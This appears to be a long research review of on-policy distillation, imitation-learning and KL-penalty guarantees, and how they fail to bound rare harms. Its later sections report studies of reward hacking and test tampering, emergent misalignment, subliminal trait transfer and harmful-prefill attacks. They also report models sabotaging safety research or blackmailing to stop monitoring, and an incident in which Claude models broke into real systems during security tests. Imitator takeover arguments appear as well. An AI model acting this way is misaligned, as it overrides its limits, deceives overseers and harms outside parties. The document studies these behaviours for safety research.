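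Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ErrOPD* by training teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of answers, an error the students almost never made. All the students in the comparison trained on their own text. After 42 updates, training with forward KL had raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. When the researchers increased the reverse-KL gradient at the decision to end or continue the list, matching the size of forward KL's, students learned the error.

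Reverse KL delays such errors but does not reliably prevent them. After 210 updates, three of eight runs with one student model had picked up the error. Versions of that student that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of answers picked it up within 42 updates. For the same reason, reverse KL can also keep a student from learning something useful. Strauss and colleagues found that forward KL taught a student to use programming interfaces released after the student itself, while reverse KL had limited success.

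### Does the benefit grow on longer tasks?

In Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments, the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which may be too short for errors to build up, so they repeated the comparison on mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens. At the lower learning rate, the student trained on its own text with reverse KL scored highest. This fits the idea that the benefit of training on the student's own text grows with answer length, but they ran each setting only once, and the subject and difficulty changed along with the length.

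*What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) trained students on a single hard problem, with answers limited to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens, and tested them on 100 other problems. For the first 4,000 tokens, the student with the 4,096-token limit matched the teacher about as well as the student with the 7,168-token limit, but then it fell behind. All four students trained on their own text, however. Training on recorded answers of the same lengths might have had the same effect, because a student with a short limit gets no practice at later positions, whoever writes the answers.

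Agents have longer tasks and can change their surroundings, so training on their own trajectories could matter more. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix software. At every turn, the teacher model supplied the action it would have taken. It also took some of the turns itself, fewer as training went on. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than with on-policy distillation, which did better than supervised fine-tuning.

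The order of these results supports the concern about unfamiliar states, but the method that relied most on the student's own actions did not perform best. The teacher's turns helped early trajectories succeed, which a weak student seldom manages alone. The methods also used different objectives, and the scores do not show whether the benefit grows with the number of turns.

A robotics experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it changes the source of the states while keeping the number of labels fixed. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes after training on 26,373 labels from the teacher's trajectories. With the same number of labels on states the student had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. The teacher's trajectories had only about 13 labels each, so training on a learner's own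 states can help a lot even on short tasks.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that longer answers can also make the on-policy target worse when a student has several teachers, because the target for whole answers can begin to favor a wrong first token. For example, suppose each step has two possible tokens and two teachers have equal weight. The expert teacher starts with the right token 90% of the time and then almost always gives the same continuation. If it starts with the wrong token, it continues at random. The other teacher chooses every token at random.

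Forward KL averages the teachers' probabilities, so its target starts with the wrong token 30% of the time at any length. Reverse KL averages their log probabilities, which here means taking the square root of the expert's probability for each complete answer and rescaling. This increases the share of probability that is spread over many answers, so with eleven tokens the target starts with the wrong token about 91% of the time.

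### Reasons that have nothing to do with length

Foster and colleagues describe three other ways interaction can help. One is that the learner may only need to represent something simpler. In their two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the right second action is easy to learn. A learner with only recordings of the expert has to reproduce the complicated rule, because it has no examples of what to do after a different first action. A learner using DAgger can make a poor first choice and learn to correct it. The number of trajectories needed grows with the rule's complexity for the first learner but not for the second.

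A result from Piskorz and colleagues may illustrate this for text. They instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while those trained in the other three ways switched almost entirely to Spanish. The teacher probably still assigned high probability to English continuations of English text, so the first group could learn from it without switching to Spanish.

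The second benefit comes from an expert who reports how much reward each possible action would lose. Foster and colleagues give an example in which this helps greatly, but only if the learner can query the expert about states it reaches itself. A teacher's token probabilities don't measure this loss, because an unlikely word may be harmless and a likely one may ruin the answer.

The third benefit comes from deliberate exploration. The learner may be able to visit a state that reveals which of two candidate policies the expert follows, even though the expert never goes there. Recordings of the expert lack this information, and DAgger doesn't deliberately seek out such states. Standard on-policy distillation doesn't either, because the student writes its usual answers. It can therefore be relied on for only the first of the three benefits.

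Sriraman and colleagues offer another explanation, which does involve length. Learning to match a noise-free expert from noisy recordings can take exponentially more data as the length H grows. When the student writes the text, the teacher's mistakes affect only the labels and do not lead the student into bad states. The data needed then grows only polynomially with H, and in some cases does not grow at all.

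The paper's experiments used chains of 31 additions and school mathematics problems. When the teacher was clean, training on recordings of its outputs was competitive. When the teacher was noisy, the paper's version of on-policy distillation did much better than training on recordings and also beat the standard version. Noise in the teacher could therefore explain why a student benefits from on-policy distillation even when it has the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. The reported comparisons vary the noise but not the length.

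### When the student can reach the teacher's level and still fail

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested whether compounding error explains what goes wrong when agents train by on-policy distillation. If so, the student's mistakes should lead it to states from which the teacher also fails. They selected states, from the fifth turn onward, where an untrained student's predictions differed most from the teacher's, and had the teacher continue from each state eight times.

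| Environment | Student's success from these states | Teacher's success after taking over | Teacher's success on test tasks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 63.1% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 33.5% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 18.6% | 27.5% | 32.0% |

The teacher did better than the student in every environment, so success was still possible from these states. But its margin was small in two environments, and it succeeded much less often than usual. The student's mistakes may explain some of that shortfall. Harder tasks or fewer remaining turns may also contribute, so the last two columns do not measure recoverability directly.

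Zhao and Yu attribute the remaining failures to how the teacher scores. One more search looks reasonable at any turn, so the teacher does not assign it a low probability, but too many searches use up the turn limit. They fine-tuned the teacher to score as it would with a successful takeover in its context. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these scores reached 81.9% on the household tasks, compared with 65.8% for ordinary on-policy distillation. It also ran out of turns about half as often.

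Three methods designed to keep training near states the teacher handles well did not do clearly better than ordinary distillation for this student. This is further evidence that drifting away from the teacher was not the main problem. The ordinarily distilled student already did slightly better than its teacher in all three environments, so it had little or no regret left for compounding error to explain. But the experiment did not include a student trained only on recorded trajectories, so it cannot show whether compounding error explains why on-policy distillation helps.

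Other failures occur because the teacher's scores are unreliable on the student's text. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base without first fine-tuning it on recorded answers. The loss fell normally, but after training 99.4% of the student's answers ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's. Even before training, the teacher gave higher scores to the student's longest and most repetitive answers.

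A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict once it has begun. The teacher then gives each repeated token a high probability, although it would rarely start a loop itself. This behavior is a counterexample to Thinking Machines' description of reverse KL as "unhackable". It also violates a condition for DAgger's advantage, which requires an expert that recovers from the student's mistakes. Excluding answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by about 3 points, and fine-tuning on recorded answers first also reduced the problem. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning.

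In two settings where distillation succeeded, Cui and colleagues found that it made correct answers more frequent without making new problems solvable. With one teacher, accuracy on recent AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But given up to 1,024 attempts, the original student could solve every problem that the trained one could. This result would be expected if training made the student go off course less often, or if it simply raised the probability of solutions the teacher prefers.

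### How much of the gain does the linear-versus-quadratic account explain?

Taken literally, the theory explains almost none of the gain from training on the model's own outputs. The benchmarks in these experiments mostly score each task as a pass or a fail. On such tasks, the classical bounds for behavior cloning and online imitation both grow linearly with the number of steps. Even with dense reward, the log-loss analysis removes the difference in growth rate if the teacher is deterministic and the student uses the same parameters at every step.

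A looser version of the account could explain part of the gain: a student makes more mistakes per token on its own text than on its teacher's, and practice on its own text reduces them. In the controlled comparison, training on the student's own text made no difference to accuracy on familiar problems with answers of about 100 tokens, but it may have helped on harder problems and longer answers. It probably also helps agents, though the agent experiments changed the objective at the same time. The largest reported savings are in training cost, and much of the advantage over reinforcement learning comes from denser feedback. None of these experiments compares training on the student's text with training on the teacher's at several lengths while keeping the task and objective fixed, so they cannot show whether the benefit grows with length, or how fast.

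## What do the bounds guarantee about rare or harmful behavior?

Benchmarks report average scores, which can stay high even when a very small share of answers is harmful. Suppose a model recommends a fatal dose of a medicine in one conversation in a million. On a pass-or-fail score, this lowers the average by at most 0.0001 percentage points, which no benchmark would detect. A service that handles a billion conversations would still produce about a thousand such answers.

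Some of the theorems apply to rare or harmful behavior because they bound distances between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. Let E be a set of trajectories that someone wants to prevent, and let p and q be the probabilities that the expert and the learner, respectively, produce a trajectory in E. A bound on any of these distances limits q in terms of p, but some distances give far weaker limits than others.

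### From a distance to the probability of one event

By the definition of total variation distance, q is at most p + D_TV.

For the squared Hellinger distance, D², we can sort all trajectories into two outcomes, harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes never increases the distance, so (√q − √p)² ≤ D², and √q is at most √p + D. Squaring this, and using the fact that 2D√p is at most p + D², gives

$$q\;\le\;\left(\sqrt{p}+D\right)^2\;\le\;2p+2D^2.$$

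The 2 in front of D² is necessary. If p = 1% and q = 4%, D² can be as low as 0.0102, so 2p + D² would be only about 3%, which is less than q.

A stronger kind of guarantee caps the ratio of probabilities. If no trajectory is more than k times as likely under the learner as under the expert, then adding up the probabilities of the trajectories in E shows that q is at most kp.

The last conversion is for a KL divergence of at most K from learner to expert. Merging outcomes doesn't increase KL either, so

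$$K\;\ge\;q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\ge\;q\ln\frac1p-\ln 2.$$

The second step holds because q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is never below −ln 2. Rearranging gives

$$q\;\le\;\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For K = 5 and p = one in a million, the limit is 41%. This is nearly exact, because a policy that causes the harm in 41% of its answers and otherwise behaves like the expert has a KL divergence of about 5.

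The table compares the four guarantees when the expert causes the harm once in a million trajectories.

| Guarantee | Highest q it allows | Harmful answers per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 0.061 | 6.1% | 61 million |
| Squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.0037 | 0.74% | 7.4 million |
| No trajectory more than 148 times as likely | 0.015% | 148,000 |
| KL from learner to expert of at most 5 | 41% | 410 million |

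The top two rows describe the same learner, which chose among a million candidates using 10,000 recordings. The limits in the bottom two rows also match, because ln 148 is about 5. A ratio cap limits the log ratio on every trajectory, whereas a KL limit applies only to its average. The policy with 41% harm has a log ratio of about 13 on harmful answers and slightly below zero on all others, which averages to 5.

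Log-loss training controls the KL divergence in the other direction, from expert to learner. This divergence, K, is at least D², so it gives a limit of the same additive form, 2p + 2K.

### How much data or testing does one in a million take?

If the expert never causes the harm, p is zero and q is at most D². The log-loss bound from Foster and colleagues guarantees that q is below one in a million only after 2,000,000 × log(|Π|/δ) recorded trajectories. With a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, that is 37 million trajectories. For a billion-parameter model, with a log class size of about 10¹⁰, it is about 2 × 10¹⁶ trajectories.

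A better way of counting candidates would reduce the logarithm but not the factor of a million, because too small a set of recordings may contain none of the rare prompts that lead to the harm.

Direct testing needs much less data. If a model causes the harm with probability q per conversation, the probability that n independent tests all show no harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 5% when q is about 3/n, so n tests without harm rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million such tests are enough to rule out a rate above one in a million, however large the model is and whether or not its class contains the expert.

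A model that gives no harmful answers in ten thousand tests could still give 300,000 per billion in use. To show that the expected number of harmful answers in a billion conversations is below one, a developer would need three billion tests without a harmful answer.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If an automatic checker misses half of them, the limit doubles. The result applies only to the version tested. A developer who retrains a model until it passes a fixed set of prompts can't use the rule on those prompts, because the model may have adapted to them.

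### Harms that the guarantees don't cover

Both the distance bounds and the testing rule assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in training or testing. Suppose a model always causes harm after one kind of prompt, which makes up one in ten million test prompts but 1% of prompts in use. Three million tests have a 74% chance of missing it, yet the harm would occur about ten million times in a billion conversations.

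A developer can allow for some prompts being more common in use than in testing. If none is more than k times as common, the limit becomes 3k/n. In this example k is 100,000, so the limit is 10%. An attacker who searches for the worst prompt can make k as large as they like, so a guarantee averaged over prompts doesn't protect against them.

Regret bounds also assume a limit on how much reward one trajectory can lose. On a pass-or-fail score, recommending a fatal dose counts the same as getting a sum wrong. If a wrong sum instead loses 1 point and the fatal recommendation loses a million, the reward range R must be at least a million, and a one-in-a-million chance of the fatal recommendation lowers the average score as much as getting every sum wrong would. The limits on q don't have this problem, because they bound how often the harm happens regardless of how bad it is.

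A policy can satisfy an imitation bound and still cause any harm that the expert also causes. Reinforcement learning bounds cover only what the training reward measures. If that reward checks only whether a program passes its tests, a policy that deletes the user's files along the way can be optimal.

### Guarantees designed for rare events

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to utility maximizers, cap the probability ratio directly. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share, for example the top 1%. No action can be more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer.

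Taylor's result covers costs of any size. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it, the expected cost of choosing from the top 1% is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, and quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly.

Best-of-N sampling from a language model has the same kind of cap. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N drawn, so its probability is at most N times its probability in a single draw. With N = 100, a harm that occurs in one in a million single draws again stays below one in 10,000. The KL divergence from the base model is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, but that KL bound alone would allow the harm in up to 38% of answers.

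The cap weakens quickly when an agent makes many separate choices. Choosing ten actions in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution, while choosing once among complete plans can make it only ten times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that the result depends heavily on the base distribution. If ordinary actions in that distribution are dangerous, a quantilizer can be even more dangerous.

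Another approach is to ask for help when uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well they predict the actions it has seen. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it. Suppose one leading candidate gives "left" 30% and "right" 70%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator goes left with probability 30% and right with probability 50%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

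As long as the true demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Requests for help can raise the action's total probability, because the demonstrator may choose the same action. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability. This factor equals 1 when the candidates agree, but it applies to a single step, and the factors multiply over many steps.

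Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests to the demonstrator become rarer over time, and that an event is unlikely under the imitator if it is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator. The theorem applies no matter how bad the event is. It also covers environments that never restart, such as driving when a crash would destroy the only car, whereas earlier theory assumed repeated episodes.

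However, the guarantee is numerically very weak. Suppose an imitator chooses between two actions at each of 1,000 steps, initially gives the true demonstrator a weight of 10%, and has a 99% chance of always keeping it among the leading candidates. The bound on the imitator's probability of causing an event falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is less than about 10^(−346,000). In practice, the theorem therefore covers only things the demonstrator would never do.

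The paper's toy example worked much better. An imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. A client would quit if the recommendations no longer fit their tastes. No client quit in 20 runs, and the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of recommendations.

To use this method, a developer must keep a demonstrator available indefinitely. The candidates must include the true demonstrator, which the paper says is often an unrealistic assumption. The developer must also estimate the true demonstrator's initial weight to decide how many candidates to take seriously, and the paper gives no general method for estimating it.

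### Is imitation safer than reinforcement learning?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of people would very likely not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then allow everyone to die. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from any person, so it would be a very bad imitation. A reinforcement learner doesn't have to act like a person. It picks actions to maximize reward, even if it understands what people want.

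The expert's probability of this event is zero, so the imitator's is at most D². A small D² is not enough on its own, because a single occurrence would be enough to cause the harm. The argument also depends on the remaining errors not being competent plans for taking control. That is plausible if the errors are random slips, since a false statement is far easier to produce by accident than a working plan that no person has ever made. The conclusion applies only to extinction, because people commit fraud and write malicious software, and an accurate imitator would too.

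Krueger (2019), in *imitation learning considered unsafe*, suggests that the errors may not be random. People plan ahead, so a flexible model trained to imitate them should learn a similar planning process, but probably not an identical one. For example, if a person plans only a limited time ahead, the model may learn to plan without that limit. It might then seek power or resources as a means to its goals, although the person never did. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters. The argument applies to imitating anything that plans over a long horizon, not only people.

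Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would rule out such a planner. No person has ever pursued a goal optimally by taking over the world to secure it, so even very careful human work looks different from an unlimited planner's output. A model that acts like a person in most situations and like an unlimited planner in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. If a small change to the model would make it predict people better, a good learning algorithm would probably make that change.

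Their reply is strong if the two kinds of planner act differently in situations the data cover. If they differ in 1% of recorded trajectories, 10,000 recordings contain about 100 cases where they differ. If they differ only in situations that no person has faced, such as having access to every computer in a company at once, the recordings contain none. The learner's choice then depends on which planner its training favors, and the imitation bounds don't apply to those situations. In the discussion below his post, Krueger makes the related point that he doesn't expect real systems to be perfectly indistinguishable from people. He is concerned about the imperfect imitators that developers might build in the coming decades.

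Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that contains an agent with its own goals, which imitates people during training so that it can act differently later. They argue that training would break down such an agent, because its only useful job during training would be to pass along the output of another part of the network that does the imitating. A fixed connection could do that equally well, and the agent's parameters would be more useful for something else. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

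### Does a KL penalty carry safety over to reinforcement learning?

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a KL penalty can fail to keep reinforcement learning safe, even when the imitator is safe and the penalty holds the trained policy close to it.

Imitation keeps the KL from the trusted person to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the KL from the trained policy to the imitator small, but neither limits the KL from the trained policy to the person. Suppose the person never does something harmful and the imitator does it once in a million answers. The KL from person to imitator is then about 0.000001, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the measure that training uses. But a KL budget of 5, which averages 0.005 per token over a thousand-token answer, still lets reinforcement learning raise the probability of harm to 41%.

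Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator must leave such openings. Their theorem covers an imitator that considers every program that could explain the person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the person well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then maximizes reward, so the two can't be distinguished using existing data.

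If the second program is longer by 20 bits, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. A reinforcement learner can then wait for the event and switch to maximizing reward, which adds about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of KL divergence. This total doesn't grow, however long the learner goes on acting that way. More training data helps only as simple events that have never happened before run out, and the paper proves that they run out extremely slowly.

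Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. If the limit is 1%, the policy that maximizes reward moves 1% of probability to the behavior with the highest reward, even if the base policy would never do it. A KL limit rules out anything the base policy never does.

Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of the model played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed KL budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies then counted as neutral and each earned half the maximum reward, and the short turns left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the teacher's first few turns, because continued silence was easy to predict after that and added little.

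With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat version's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least about as often. The paper concludes that developers should consider the total KL, not the KL per token.

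The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget allows a lasting switch to simple behavior that people would rarely show. It doesn't test the whole theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, and neither the model nor its training closely matched the ideal imitator in the proof.

To fix this, the paper proposes measuring KL from the cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does, as long as the person's true policy is among its leading candidates. Limiting KL from the imitator then also limits KL from the person, and the agent cannot do anything the person would never do. But if the person does something harmful one time in a million, a KL limit of 5 nats still allows the agent to do it with 41% probability. The agent must also sometimes stop and ask for help,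 and nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models.

### When a few answers have very wrong rewards

Errors in the reward can make a KL penalty ineffective even if the base model is safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. Whether the penalty helps depends on how often the reward has extremely large errors on the base model's answers.

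Suppose the base model's chance of getting a reward above t falls off as 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A policy can produce answers with rewards above a million one time in 100,000 and otherwise act like the base model. This raises the average reward by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance instead falls off exponentially, as e^(−t), the same change produces a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

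Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL divergence, yet are no better than the base model in true value. Such a policy can look normal in 99,999 answers out of 100,000 and exploit the reward in the other one. Training won't necessarily find one, because other policies can also score well.

The outcome is better if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails. Relaxing the penalty then raises the true value without limit, provided it has no upper bound. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors have light tails and average zero. For example, if only mediocre answers have large errors, an extremely high reward usually belongs to a mediocre answer that the reward model has overrated. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors depend on the true value. This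 would explain why Gao and colleagues (2023) saw quality fall as models optimized a learned reward too far.

They also examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked light-tailed. They searched for high-scoring strings of tokens and found only modest gains from extremely unlikely text. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. The search couldn't cover all possible text, and it measured the rewards rather than their errors.

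A pass-or-fail reward has no tail, so this kind of failure can't occur, but a rare exploit can still become common despite a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy's odds of passing are e^(1/β) times the base model's, even if the base model passes only by cheating. Suppose a base model never solves a programming problem but passes by tampering with the tests in one attempt in a million. At β = 0.1, the best policy tampers in about 2% of attempts, and at β = 0.05, in 99.8%. If the base model also solves the problem honestly in 1% of attempts, tampering stays near 0.01% at either setting, because honest solutions gain by the same factor.

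## What has been observed when a well-trained model behaves unsafely?

Researchers have documented several ways a model can learn its training task well and still behave harmfully in situations the bounds do not cover.

### Flawed code and broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions too, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational.

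Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. When the training data mixed correct and wrong answers, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment for health advice, and 75% for code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small model with 7 billion parameters gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on bad advice, and misaligned ones more than 40% of the time afterwards.

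An imitation bound for this training compares the model with the source of the flawed answers, on requests like those in the data. The fine-tuning data contain no questions about money, so the bound can hold however the model answers one. The original model and the educational control both learn to write insecure code, but only the original misbehaves elsewhere, so their error on the training task can't explain the difference.

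A likely explanation is that the model treats a flawed answer as evidence about who is writing, as it does with British spelling. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found a pattern that appears when the model processes quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Taking on such a character lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the training data more likely, but it also changes the model's other answers.

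Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it also became misaligned on other prompts. A reward score contains much less information than a written answer, which suggests the model already had some representation of the misaligned behavior.

Good behavior also generalizes from narrow training. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misaligned answers. Fine-tuning it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, left only 0.5%.

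### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could notice that the code was insecure, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also acquire a trait from data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, as *Mechanist* (2026) describes it, researchers first give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to be obsessed with cats. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as number sequences, and the researchers discard any output that might hint at the trait. They fine-tune a student on what remains and ask it about its favorite animal. The student sometimes shares the teacher's obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example answer.

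The imitation bound covers only the number prompts, so it does not limit the student's answers about animals. But the expert here is the teacher together with its hidden instruction, and that expert's answers do favor cats. The student has become more like this expert on prompts outside the training data, which is often what developers want. Filtering removed the visible signs of the trait, but the data still came from the same expert.

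The effect requires the student and teacher to share a base model, so the same recordings can lead to different behavior depending on the student's initial parameters. The log-loss bound does not account for those parameters.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes work that traced the transfer to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits, such as an obsession with cats or with owls, would predict different tokens. Masking these tokens during training mostly removes the transfer.

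*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that masking requires the developer to know which trait to look for. It also cites evidence that the effect disappears when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) differs between training and testing, so a test that uses a different system prompt from training could miss a trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for only the teacher's own trait could also miss some.

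### Safety training that changes mainly the first words

A lack of recovery data hurt the imitators in the kart and Mario experiments, and it can also weaken safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base models with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful requests. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The safety-trained version gave no harmful answers, and it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

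Starting the base model's answer with a short refusal reduced its rate of harmful answers to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. Safety training can therefore get most of its benefit by changing only the first few tokens. The KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models was indeed much larger at those tokens than at later ones. When the safety-trained models had to continue an answer that began with harmful text, their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that opening got longer.

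Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

A bound on a model's average behavior can hold as long as the model generates every token, because it seldom starts a harmful answer. The bound doesn't apply when something else determines the opening and puts the model in a state it would almost never reach by itself. The error rate on the learner's own states, ε′, doesn't cover this case either, so training on the model's own outputs is not enough to fix the problem.

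Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then return to a refusal. Training on these examples changed the model's predictions later in the answer and often made the model more robust. The examples play the same role as the expert's corrections in DAgger, except that the researchers constructed the bad states instead of collecting them from the learner.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages had an effect deeper into the response than a standard method did. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 at tokens 20 to 100 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method.

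### Learning to exploit the reward

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable checks. Once the models learned to cheat, they also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that further training on human feedback only partly helped, because the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming.

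The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents cheating as acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both the problem and the remedy with Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it had to cheat to pass. The models that learned to cheat also became more willing to frame a colleague, or to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

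The reinforcement learning bounds allow cheating that earns the training reward, and they don't cover the blackmail and framing, which occurred on other tasks. Inoculation greatly changes behavior on other tasks but leaves the training reward unchanged, so a guarantee based only on that reward cannot account for this change. Presenting insecure code as educational changed behavior on other tasks in a similar way.

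The evidence on inoculation is mostly favorable. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it. But Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried preparing a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to express this view, even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models without this preparation. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change its behavior.

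Reward hacking doesn't always lead to such broad misbehavior. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no egregious misalignment in two open models trained on a varied set of exploitable tasks. According to the paper, these tasks were almost certainly less realistic than Anthropic's.

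Anthropic's 2026 study *Training a misaligned reward seeker* trained a model in 80 exploitable environments taken from Anthropic's actual training. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing its target as real. The model never did this before the training. In tests without a clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, so an ordinary safety evaluation could easily have missed the problem.

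### Attacks on real systems during tests

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed similar behavior outside a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. The model then entered a company's database using credentials leaked by one of those machines.

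During a run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test this judgment, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly recognized the evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with small changes. Just before the model committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays. A reminder to stay within the task's scope worked much better, though its effect faded quickly:

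| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
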